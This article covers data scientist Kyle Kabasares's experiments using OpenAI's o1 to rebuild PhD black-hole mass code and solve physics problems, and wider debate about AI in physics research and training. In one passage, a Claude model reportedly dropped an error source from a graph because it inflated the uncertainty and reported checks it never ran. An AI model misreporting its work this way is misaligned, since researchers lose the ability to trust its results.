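# Kyle Kabasares on AI's future role in scientific research and careers

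## Who is Kyle Kabasares, and what did o1 do with their PhD code?

Kyle Kabasares is a data scientist with a PhD in physics who makes YouTube videos about physics, mathematics and artificial intelligence. They drew wide attention in September 2024, when they asked o1, a language model OpenAI had just released, to rebuild a program from their doctoral research. The program estimates the masses of black holes at the centres of galaxies. Kabasares had needed most of a year to write it, but with o1 they had a version running in about an hour.

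Kabasares earned their PhD at the University of California, Irvine, under the astronomer Aaron Barth. They defended their dissertation, "Black Holes and Revelations", on 5 June 2023 and posted the recording as *Kyle Kabasares Physics PhD Dissertation Defense (University of California, Irvine)*. They then left academia for data work at the Bay Area Environmental Research Institute, at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. On their YouTube page, Kabasares writes that they are "no longer an active researcher in the field", though they still read their former colleagues' papers, and that they are not a full-time AI researcher either. When they tested o1, they knew the black hole program well enough to tell sensible output from nonsense, but they were making what they later called "silly little experiments with AI", without the controls of a formal study.

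### How the program weighs a black hole

A black hole gives off no light, so astronomers measure its mass from its pull on the matter around it. In some galaxies, a thin disc of cold gas circles the centre. Carbon monoxide in the gas emits radio waves at a known frequency, which the gas's motion shifts up on the side of the disc moving towards Earth and down on the side moving away. ALMA (the Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array), a radio telescope in Chile, records the shift at each point of the disc. In gas-dynamical modelling, astronomers fit a model of rotating gas to the speeds calculated from these shifts to estimate the black hole's mass.

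The basic physics fits on one line. If gas moves in a circle at speed v and at distance r from the centre, the mass inside its orbit is

M = v²r/G

where G is the gravitational constant, about 0.0043 when distances are in parsecs (one parsec is about 3.26 light years), speeds in kilometres per second and masses in Suns. Take gas moving at 500 km/s at a distance of 50 parsecs. Then M is 500² × 50 / 0.0043, or about 2.9 billion solar masses. This is the mass of everything inside the orbit, including any stars there, so it sets a ceiling on the black hole and does not measure it.

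In *Measurement of the Black Hole Mass in NGC 1332 from ALMA Observations*, Barth, Boizelle and colleagues (2016) studied NGC 1332, a real galaxy with similar numbers. They saw gas moving at about 500 km/s near its centre and fitted their model to the region within 50 parsecs, but found a black hole of about 660 million solar masses, less than a quarter of the figure above. By the same formula, a black hole of that mass would by itself drive gas at 500 km/s only at about 11 parsecs, and at 50 parsecs it would account for about 240 km/s. The fastest gas must therefore lie well inside the 50-parsec region, so pairing its speed with the outer radius would overstate the mass more than fourfold.

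Separating the black hole from everything else takes a longer program. Kabasares, Barth and colleagues (2022), in *Black Hole Mass Measurements of Early-Type Galaxies NGC 1380 and NGC 6861*, describe one in the programming language Python, which they adapted from an older framework in another language, IDL. It splits the speed of the gas into three contributions:

v² = GM/r + Υv²(stars) + v²(gas)

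M is the mass of the black hole alone. v(stars) and v(gas) are the speeds that the gravity of the stars and the gas disc would each produce alone. Υ is the factor that converts the starlight in Hubble Space Telescope images into stellar mass.

The program starts with a guess and builds an artificial observation from it. It computes the speed of the gas across the disc, on a grid three times finer in each direction than ALMA's pixels, because speeds change steeply near the centre. It tilts the disc to match the galaxy's angle as seen from Earth and keeps only the part of each speed along the line of sight. It then gives each patch of gas a bell-shaped spectral line, which turbulence widens, and scales the line to the brightness of the carbon monoxide at that point. The telescope blurs neighbouring points together, so the program blurs its model by the same amount. It then compares the artificial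 observation with the real one and adjusts the settings to minimise the mismatch. There are at least nine settings: the black hole's mass, the factor Υ, two coordinates for the disc's centre, two angles for its orientation, the turbulence, the galaxy's redshift and an overall brightness. For the galaxy NGC 1380, the program fitted them to 3,782 data points.

Dust causes more trouble than any of these steps. It hides part of the starlight, and if the model has too few stars near the centre, the fit compensates with a heavier black hole. Kabasares and colleagues ran the NGC 1380 fit under four assumptions about dust. The black hole's mass was 185 million solar masses with no correction and 102 million with the heaviest correction. Their preferred model gave 147 million, with an uncertainty of about 40%. The gas disc's mass usually matters much less. *Gas-dynamical Mass Measurements of the Supermassive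 Black Holes in the Early-Type Galaxies* (2024) puts the discs in two other galaxies at 69 million and 39 million solar masses, and finds that including or leaving out the gas adds little to the error on the black hole's mass.

### The one-hour test

OpenAI released o1-preview, the version that did much of the work in Kabasares's test, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI describes its companion, o1-mini, as a faster version that is good at coding. Both are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the training rewards productive chains of these steps, which teaches o1 to break a hard problem into simpler parts, correct its mistakes and change approach when one fails. o1-preview did much better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, in physics and programming, the two skills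 that Kabasares's task required. On the physics part of a set of PhD-level science questions, it scored 89%, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. In simulated programming contests, it reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o. OpenAI added that such results did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects".

Kabasares published a video of the experiment and said in the title that the two models "Wrote My PhD Code in 1 Hour". The code had taken Kabasares about a year to write. Let's Play Index, which compiles video statistics, lists the video at 107,209 views, the second most on the channel. In other videos, Kabasares gave o1 textbook problems.

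The fullest account of the test that names Kabasares is a short Russian-language post on Astana Hub, the site of a technology park in Kazakhstan, which relays what Kabasares told reporters. According to the post, Kabasares used six prompts over 60 minutes, and the original code had taken them about ten months. The post doesn't describe the prompts, but they may have resembled those in AIML API's *GPT o1*, a sales blog with a closely matching story about a student it calls Alex. The student pastes in the methods section of their research paper without any example code, and the model writes a program, corrects it along the way and produces its own artificial inputs for it. Because the blog is advertising and never mentions Kabasares, its details are plausible but weak evidence of what happened in their test.

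Two points are firmer. The program ran, and Kabasares was impressed. "I was just in awe," they told *Nature* in October 2024.

Astana Hub reports that Kabasares also described limits to the result. The program ran on synthetic data, which a program generates, instead of real telescope observations. Kabasares had asked o1 to create these data and said this was why the work went so quickly; their own research code had to handle real observations. To do real work, the new program would need more inputs, which other software would have to prepare. Kabasares concluded that the code was a basis to build on and still needed improvement. The post ends by declaring, in its own words, that AI cannot replace a real specialist, and there is no reason to attribute that claim to Kabasares. The asterisk after "1 Hour" in the video's title most likely refers to the limits Kabasares described, though this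 is an inference.

The 2022 paper shows how much the phrase "other software" covers. Before Kabasares and colleagues could use the fitting program, they needed separate packages to turn ALMA's raw signals into images, one for each frequency, to clean and combine the Hubble exposures, to model the blur of Hubble's optics, and to fit the starlight. At several of these stages the astronomers also had to make judgements, such as which pixels the dust had spoiled.

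Synthetic data are a normal tool in this field, but a program can do very well on them and still be far from a trustworthy measurement. In the same paper, Kabasares and colleagues made 150 copies of their best model of NGC 1380, added random noise to each and ran the fit again. The resulting black hole masses differed by only about 1.4%, while the uncertainty on the real measurement is about 40%. The spread was so much smaller because synthetic data obey the assumptions of the model that produced them, such as a perfectly thin disc and a known distribution of stars. A real galaxy may have a slightly warped disc and an unknown amount of dust.

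The program that o1 wrote passed the easier kind of test. A harder test would be to run it on the ALMA data for NGC 1380, with the same model of the stars, and see whether it returned Kabasares's published result of about 147 million solar masses. Neither Astana Hub nor AIML API mentions such a run. Without one, the hour o1 took to draft the fitting program is not directly comparable to the ten months Kabasares spent on a tool that had produced a measurement other astronomers could use.

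### Why a published method is easier to reproduce

If o1 did work from the methods section of a paper, most of the difficult decisions had already been made. In the 2022 paper, the program blurs its model on ALMA's original pixels, because blurring on the finer grid is very slow and two earlier studies had found that it hardly changes the answer. It averages the NGC 1380 data in blocks of seven by seven pixels, because the noise in neighbouring pixels is related and would otherwise spoil the measure of fit. It fits only the inner half of the disc, because a fit to the whole disc can return a black hole mass that is very precise but wrong. Someone had to discover each of these things, often by trying the alternative first, before a reader of the paper could follow them as instructions.

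Kabasares also started with existing work, the IDL framework that Barth and others had already used to weigh the black holes in two galaxies. But the 2022 paper describes changes to that framework, including a noise estimate that varies across the image, where earlier work had assumed uniform noise. A model that reads about this improvement can code it in seconds, but that is little evidence of whether the model would have seen the need for it.

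Others who tried o1 that month noticed the same distinction. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2024), found that o1 could reach a correct solution with plenty of hints, but "did not generate the key conceptual ideas on its own". Tao compared the experience to advising a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student.

This limit applied to the models of 2024 and has since shifted. The University of Arizona (2026) reports that the astrophysicist Chi-kwan Chan and collaborators are using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to generate, test and refine new numerical methods for simulating the surroundings of black holes. They already have candidate algorithms that could dramatically speed up the calculations. This work is much closer to devising a method than anything in Kabasares's test, although researchers again set the problem.

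A second difficulty is training-data contamination. The method was already published, and a model that recalls an answer from its training data can appear to be reasoning. The paper by Kabasares and colleagues appeared in June 2022, and Thompson (2024), a commentator who collects technical figures on AI models, puts the end of o1's training data at October 2023. Barth's work on NGC 1332 had been out for years by then, so the training data may well have included the method. It is unclear whether Kabasares's own code was also public in that period, which would make the problem worse, or whether Kabasares allowed for contamination when judging the result. Inspecting o1's reasoning would not have settled the matter, because OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought.

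If o1 reproduced parts of the program from old papers in its training data, the test is much weaker evidence of whether it could reason through an unfamiliar research problem. An astronomer who only needs a fitting program has no reason to mind, as long as the program is correct.

Physicists have since found a cleaner way to test that second question. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) describes how the theorist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected results that physicists had worked out but never published, so no model could have read the answers. Each result was about a day's work for a leading expert. GPT-6 Astra, a much later OpenAI model than o1, still solved nearly 90% of the problems on the first marking. Kabasares's program would not have suited such a test, because its method was published more than two years before o1 came out.

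## How does Kabasares expect AI to change research, and what must people still check?

Kabasares has made few forecasts about AI, and those are general. The plainest is from autumn 2025, when they wrote on their YouTube page that "AI is here to stay". In the same post they said they struggle to keep up with new AI tools and sometimes wonder whether their voice on the subject matters. Their judgments of particular tests show their views on research more clearly. For example, Astana Hub reported that they considered o1's program only a basis for further work.

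McCoy and Joyce (2024) interviewed Kabasares at greater length about the future in *EP 30* of the podcast Humanity Unchained, less than a month after OpenAI released o1-preview. About seven of the 41 minutes went to AI's impact on various fields and another twenty to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The conversation covered healthcare, labour problems and the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who expects human-level AI by 2029. Kabasares also talked about their work at NASA Earth Exchange and about using supercomputers and machine learning on Earth science data. The hosts call Kabasares's outlook hopeful, but their episode notes include no date for AGI and no prediction about which parts of research AI will take over.

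### Tests that looked like research

Kabasares also gave AI models tasks closer to a scientist's work than the channel's textbook problems. Let's Play Index lists one video in which o1-preview had one attempt to build a Python prototype of old astronomy software. According to its title, another video shows Gemini Experimental 1121, a trial Google model, doing about ten weeks of quantum mechanics research in about ten minutes. In January 2025, Kabasares tested DeepSeek-R1, o1-pro and Gemini 2.0 as physics researchers. The following month, they asked deep-research tools from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity to write about their PhD topic. These tools search the web and write a long report with citations.

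These titles name the tasks and the models, but not how well the models did or how Kabasares checked them. The ten-week figure is especially hard to interpret. If Gemini started from a finished project, with the hard decisions already made, its ten minutes are comparable only to the time spent on the last part of the work.

The tasks also differ in how easy they are to check. A new version of old software is the easiest, because a tester can run both programs on the same input and compare the numbers. Checking a report on black hole masses takes an expert, who has to follow the citations and notice what is missing. Kabasares could do this for their own PhD topic, but a newcomer to the field, who has the most to gain from such a report, could not. An open research question has no known answer, so checking a proposed one requires new data or a separate derivation.

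### The Weinberg problem

A smaller test has the fullest record. In *DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI o1-Pro Solve an Astrophysics Problem*, Kabasares (2025) gave the same prompt to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing power. Kabasares had modified the problem from one in *Lectures on Astrophysics* by the Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg, which makes it harder for a model to recall a printed solution, though the method is standard.

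The problem concerns a cloud of gas whose density is k/r, where r is the distance from the centre and k is a constant. This density is unrealistic, according to the prompt. The gas pressure is s² times the density, where s is the speed of sound in the gas. The models had to find the radius R of the smallest sphere that will collapse under its own gravity, and then verify the answer by calculating the sphere's energies.

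The solution starts with the mass. A thin shell at distance r has an area of 4πr² and a density of k/r, so it holds a mass of 4πkr for each unit of thickness. Adding up the shells out to R gives

M = 2πkR²

The heat energy of the gas, K, is one and a half times its pressure, added up over the volume:

K = (3/2)s²M = 3πks²R²

For the gravitational energy, W, each shell feels the pull of the mass inside it. Adding up the shells again gives

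W = −(8π²/3)Gk²R³

The virial theorem, a standard result about systems held together by gravity, states that a sphere in balance has 2K + W = 0. Heat energy grows as R² and gravitational energy as R³, so gravity wins in any sphere larger than

R = 9s²/(4πGk)

At that radius, K is 243s⁶/(16πG²k) and W is −2K, as the theorem requires. For cold gas with a sound speed of 0.2 km/s and a density of 10 solar masses per cubic parsec at one parsec from the centre, R is about 0.67 parsecs and the sphere contains about 28 solar masses.

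Kabasares reported that both models reached the correct final answers and that they were "very impressed".

The second half of the problem is a weak check on the first. If a model used the familiar formula for the gravitational energy of a sphere of uniform density, W = −3GM²/(5R), it would get R = 10s²/(4πGk), which is 11% too large because this cloud is denser towards the centre. If the model used the same formula again in the second half, the energies would still balance exactly. An astronomer who already had the correct answer would spot the error at once, but one who didn't would have to add up the shells again.

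A model could answer the exercise correctly and still mislead someone studying a real cloud, because the calculation leaves out the inward pressure of the gas outside the sphere. Including that pressure reduces the radius at which the sphere starts to contract to 3s²/(4πGk), a third of the earlier value. In the example above, the critical sphere would then hold about 3 solar masses instead of 28, a difference of about a factor of nine.

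### Right answers, running code and valid results

Kabasares fact-checked o1-preview's answers to graduate-level astronomy problems in one video. The video's title doesn't show how many answers were right, but other testers found errors in the same model's work. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, found that it did much better than GPT-4 had a year earlier but was still well short of perfect, and that it often made mistakes on problems involving spatial reasoning. Tao, in the comment that Willison quoted, noted "some non-trivial mistakes".

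In another video, Kabasares announced that they were deleting several of their maths and physics tests of AI models, and later posted a follow-up. Neither title gives a reason, so the deletions are not evidence that the models had failed or that the tests were faulty.

Any such test is hard to judge without knowing what counts as success. A final answer is correct if it matches the key, but the steps behind it may still be unsound, because two errors can cancel out and a model can recall an answer without deriving it. Code can run to the end and still calculate the wrong thing. A program containing the uniform-sphere formula, for example, would run without an error message. A valid scientific result also needs suitable data, tested assumptions, and an uncertainty that allows for the weaknesses of both.

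Kabasares's own research shows that code can run and still be far from producing a result. The program he and his colleagues used for NGC 1380 ran under every assumption about dust, but it could not determine which one suited the galaxy, so the astronomers had to decide. o1's program had run only on synthetic data and never reached that stage.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap in current AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search and run their own code. Its 56 tasks are drawn from physicists' own research projects. For each one, an agent had to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. A run passed only if its numbers were right and it met the requirements that the physicist who set the task considered essential. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the numbers right in 45.8% of its runs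 but passed in only 27.4%.

### Which limits belonged to the models of 2024?

Kabasares said that o1's program needed extra inputs and other software to prepare them. That was mostly a limit of AI tools in 2024. o1-preview wrote code in a chat window for Kabasares to run, whereas an agent can run programs itself, read the error messages and try again. In March 2026, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, described how an earlier Claude model did a calculation about the debris from particle collisions using only his written instructions. Claude compiled an old simulation program, analysed the output and drafted the paper. The project took two weeks instead of the usual year.

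The view that AI produces only a basis for further work also looks dated, at least for calculations with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's final score was 49 out of 50 on the unpublished problems that Raju's group collected. Several of its answers had looked wrong until the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Kagan-Kans also reports a case much like Kabasares's PhD-code test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to recreate the core of a physicist's thesis, which had originally required a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand.

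People had chosen the question in all these cases, as Kabasares did in their tests. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are poor at judging which problems are worth pursuing and at switching to a simpler, equally interesting one when the original proves too hard. GPT-6 Astra passed only 23.2% of its runs on the longer FrontierPhysics projects, where it had to find its own method.

The need for an independent check has held up best. o1 wrote both Kabasares's program and the data it ran on, so the two could share a mistake. You et al. found the same weakness in GPT-6 Astra's failed runs. In 48% of the failures, the reasoning was not rigorous enough, and a typical fault was a check that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. Gaps in physics knowledge seldom caused the failures.

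Schwartz ran into worse problems with Claude. It left one source of error out of a graph because that source made the uncertainty look too large, then smoothed the curve. It also reported checks that it had not done. The paper's central formula was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm where the problem was. Asking GPT and Gemini to check the work helped, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

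Chi-kwan Chan's black hole simulations show how an expert can work with this limit. According to OpenAI's *Creating new simulations of black holes with Codex*, Chan would need ten days to come up with ten new approximations, while Codex can do it in minutes. OpenAI is promoting its product here, but it acknowledges that Chan still implements and verifies each one.

Human answers need checking too. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 AI answers that physics tests had counted as wrong and found genuine physics errors by the model in only 12, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who wrote one of the faulty solutions in TheoPhysEval, now has GPT-6 Astra look for mistakes in one of their own old papers each day. Karch told Kagan-Kans that it comments on nearly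 every one, and Karch then has to work out which comments are right.

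## What does Kabasares think AI means for students and early-career scientists?

Kabasares's reported views on students come from a test of o1 on homework problems. Soon after the model came out, they gave it three problems from John David Jackson's *Classical Electrodynamics*, a standard graduate textbook on electricity and magnetism. According to the technology news site WebProNews, o1 took 122 seconds on the first problem and 21 on the second. Kabasares reportedly said a typical student would need a week and a half. The site reports that they thought such a model makes cheating easy, but also gives a student who uses it well a study partner at any hour.

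WebProNews is a weak source. It quotes Kabasares as wishing they had had the tool "20 years ago", or about 2004, nearly two decades before they finished their PhD. The site may have garbled the remark or taken it from someone else. The times and opinions it attributes to Kabasares are plausible but unconfirmed.

### What the times measure

Jackson's problems often need only a few physical laws but a lot of mathematics. In one of the easier ones, which may not be among the three Kabasares chose, the student has to find the electric field of each of three spheres of radius a and total charge Q. One is a conductor, one has its charge spread evenly, and the third has a charge density that varies as rⁿ, where r is the distance from the centre and n is greater than −3.

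Outside the spheres, all three fields are the same as that of a point charge. Inside, the field at distance r depends only on the charge closer to the centre. In the third sphere, a thin shell at distance s has an area proportional to s² and a density proportional to sⁿ, so its charge is proportional to sⁿ⁺². Adding up the shells gives a charge of Q(r/a)ⁿ⁺³ within r, and a field of

E = Qrⁿ⁺¹/(4πε₀aⁿ⁺³)

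where ε₀ is a constant that sets the strength of electric forces. With n = 0, this is the field of the evenly charged sphere. As n grows, the charge crowds towards the surface and the field inside fades to zero, as in the conductor. A student who notices this has learned more than three answers.

A week and a half is a long time for one problem, even a much harder one. UC Santa Cruz (2026) allows two weeks for each homework set in its graduate course on the book, and Purdue University's *Homework Set #8* (2025) contains five of Jackson's problems. A student with two weeks for five problems has less than three days for each, and usually has other courses. The week and a half Kabasares reported makes more sense as the time between receiving a homework set and handing it in. If so, comparing it with o1's 122 seconds greatly exaggerates the model's lead.

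The speed also doesn't show that o1 worked the answers out, because its training data may well have included solutions to the problems Kabasares used. Physicists have shared solutions to Jackson's problems for decades. Van Wijk (1996) let readers freely copy the solutions in *Answers To a Selection of Problems from Classical Electrodynamics*, and Howard University's *Electromagnetic Theory I* page lists other free solutions.

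Testers can reduce this risk by writing new problems. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) assembled 57 theoretical physics problems, from undergraduate to research level, none of them from public collections. Kabasares took smaller steps in the same direction, modifying the Weinberg problem and, in another video, giving o1 what the title calls a "disguised" version of the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics.

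### Cheating and studying with the same tool

Contamination makes no difference to a student who wants to cheat, because a solution the model recalls earns the same marks as one it derives. Students could copy published answers to Jackson's problems long before o1, but those answers fit only the problems as published. Purdue's homework set alters one of its five problems by telling students to ignore the effects of materials and solve it for a vacuum. A student copying the original answer would have to work out which terms to drop, but with a capable model they could paste in the altered problem.

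This is a serious problem for courses that rely on work done at home. At Santa Cruz, homework counted for 40% of the grade and a take-home exam for another 20%. UC Santa Cruz's *Physics 214 Supplemental problems* (2026), a make-up assignment for the course, forbade "AI help such as ChatGPT" but allowed the textbook and notes. That rule is hard to enforce when nobody watches the student work. *The AI crisis for teaching* (2026), an essay by an astrophysicist, argues that physics teachers can no longer assess students as they used to and need new ways to certify that students "genuinely know something".

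The study partner is useful in a different way, because it can help students find mistakes while they are still working on a problem. Suppose a student working on the charged spheres forgets that the outer shells have larger areas. They will find a charge of Q(r/a)ⁿ⁺¹ within r, which looks reasonable, and may not learn of the mistake until the marked homework comes back. A model could prompt them to try n = 0. The charge within r should then grow with the volume, as r³, but the student's formula makes it grow as r. They could find the missing factor themselves that evening. The instructor at Santa Cruz was available for two hours on Mondays or by appointment, so help at any hour would be a gain. The model can also be wrong, and a student is less likely than Kabasares to notice.

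If the student asks for the full solution instead, they may never learn why the areas matter. Minas Karamanis, a cosmologist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries about this loss in Ergosphere's *The machines are fine*. Karamanis argues that students build the understanding they need for original research while they are confused, so those who let a machine do the thinking miss out on that understanding. They "haven't saved time," Karamanis writes in a passage that Sokol (2026) quotes in *The Last Astronomers*.

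That argument is Karamanis's. Kabasares's reported warning is about cheating, a narrower problem, because a student can lose the practice without breaking any rule. The advice on Howard University's page to use worked solutions "with care, caution and comprehension" is sensible in either case.

### Careers, with and without AI

Several of Kabasares's videos are about careers, but most of their titles don't mention AI. In *I'm Leaving Academia After My PhD*, he announces a decision he appears to have made more than a year before o1 existed. *Why Physics Majors Can't Get Hired (Easily)* is one of the channel's ten most-watched videos, with 22,810 views on Let's Play Index. Another video discusses the stigma of leaving a PhD programme with a master's degree. The titles don't suggest that Kabasares blames AI for physics graduates' trouble finding work.

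Kabasares has made no known forecast about jobs, in physics or elsewhere. Some of Kabasares's other videos connect AI with jobs, but their titles are questions. Kabasares asked whether several language models were smart enough to work at Google, and whether Manus, an AI agent, could be "a PhD-Level Assistant". The closest to a forecast is *Revisiting Astronomer Frank Shu's AI Predictions from 1982*, which is about someone else's predictions.

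In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the California State University system would provide ChatGPT Edu, a version of its chatbot for education, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff and faculty. OpenAI called it the largest deployment of ChatGPT to date. Kabasares responded the next day with *A Californian PhD Reacts*, though the title doesn't show whether they approved. By the reasoning WebProNews attributes to them, the deal would give students both a study partner and an easy way to cheat.

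Kabasares's career path is common. Hogg (2026) writes in *Why do we do astrophysics?* that only a small fraction of astrophysics PhDs become research astrophysicists, and that most go into other technical work, such as technology, finance or engineering. Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, counts the training they receive as one of the field's benefits to society. If AI takes over the coding and data analysis in a PhD, it could weaken students' preparation for jobs outside astronomy as well.

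### "AI is here to stay"

In autumn 2025, Kabasares wrote that AI was here to stay and admitted to doubts about keeping up and being heard. Two of their videos had "profoundly changed the direction" of the channel a year earlier. A heavier workload at their job had kept them from posting for a month. They had expressed a similar feeling in a video about an event held by the chip company Cerebras, asking in the video's title whether anyone else feels "AI burnout".

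These doubts concern Kabasares's role as a commentator on AI. Kabasares did not say that young scientists would become unnecessary, and planned to teach more. They wrote that education had always been a central theme of their channel and that they wanted to be "the type of educator that some people felt they never had". Earlier that year, they had asked viewers to choose a topic in physics or maths for a series of perhaps 10 to 20 videos, each about half an hour or longer, an idea they took from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's lessons on building neural networks. Kabasares evidently still saw a use for long explanations by a person, months after testing models that could write explanations on demand.

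### Will AI hollow out astrophysics training?

By 2026, astrophysicists were arguing about whether students would still learn to do research at all. Sokol writes in *Science* that many researchers fear the death of astrophysics "as a human endeavor" if scientists unleash AI in every part of their work. TechRadar's *AI tools could lead to nothing less than the death of astrophysics* gave the bleakest account, but its headline leaves out "as a human endeavor." TechRadar also states that younger researchers now lack critical thinking, which Sokol reports only as something researchers fear could happen.

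One incident in the article shows why students took the argument personally. In September 2025, a speaker at New York University ran Denario, a system of AI agents, during a talk. As it produced papers on the screen behind him, he told an audience of mostly graduate students that such tools made graduate students unnecessary. Matthew Daunt, a doctoral student there, was annoyed and thought even the best of the papers didn't look very useful.

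The talk led Hogg to write *Why do we do astrophysics?* Hogg argues that a supervisor should give a student work because it will benefit the student, and that people become astrophysicists only by doing new research themselves. If machines did nearly all the research, students would lose that training, and eventually there would be no astrophysicists. Hogg also opposes a ban, because universities would have to police their own researchers and early-career scientists would lose a faster way to work. Hogg doesn't settle on a policy between these two extremes, but likes a colleague's rule of thumb that researchers should ask a model only for what they would ask of a colleague who isn't a co-author, such as help speeding up code they wrote themselves.

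Cecilia Garraffo, who leads the AstroAI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, replies that the aim is to find the truth. If AI finds it faster, Garraffo told Sokol, holding back so that people can feel they discovered it is "very narcissistic, in a way". Ideally, though, Garraffo would have AI stop improving while people still choose the questions and interpret the answers. *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026) answers Hogg differently, attributing much of the alarm to equating astrophysics with writing papers. That is a good reply to the fear that machines will flood the journals, but a weaker one to the concern that students will never learn to derive a result or debug a program.

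The best figures so far are about writing. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) examined nearly all US science and engineering dissertations from 2019 to 2026. They found AI-generated writing in 29% of those filed in 2026 and none before 2023. Graduates who used it were less likely than others in the same programme and year to enter academic research, and more likely to go into industry. This doesn't show that AI drove them out of academia, since students who already planned to leave may have been more willing to let a model write for them.

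Scientists who trained before AI tools arrived have an advantage. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, Garraffo's deputy, told Sokol that he was in a "sweet spot" because he had learned to code and supervise students without AI, so he could benefit from the tools without trusting them blindly. Kabasares was in a similar position when they tested o1, because they had written the original black hole program themselves.
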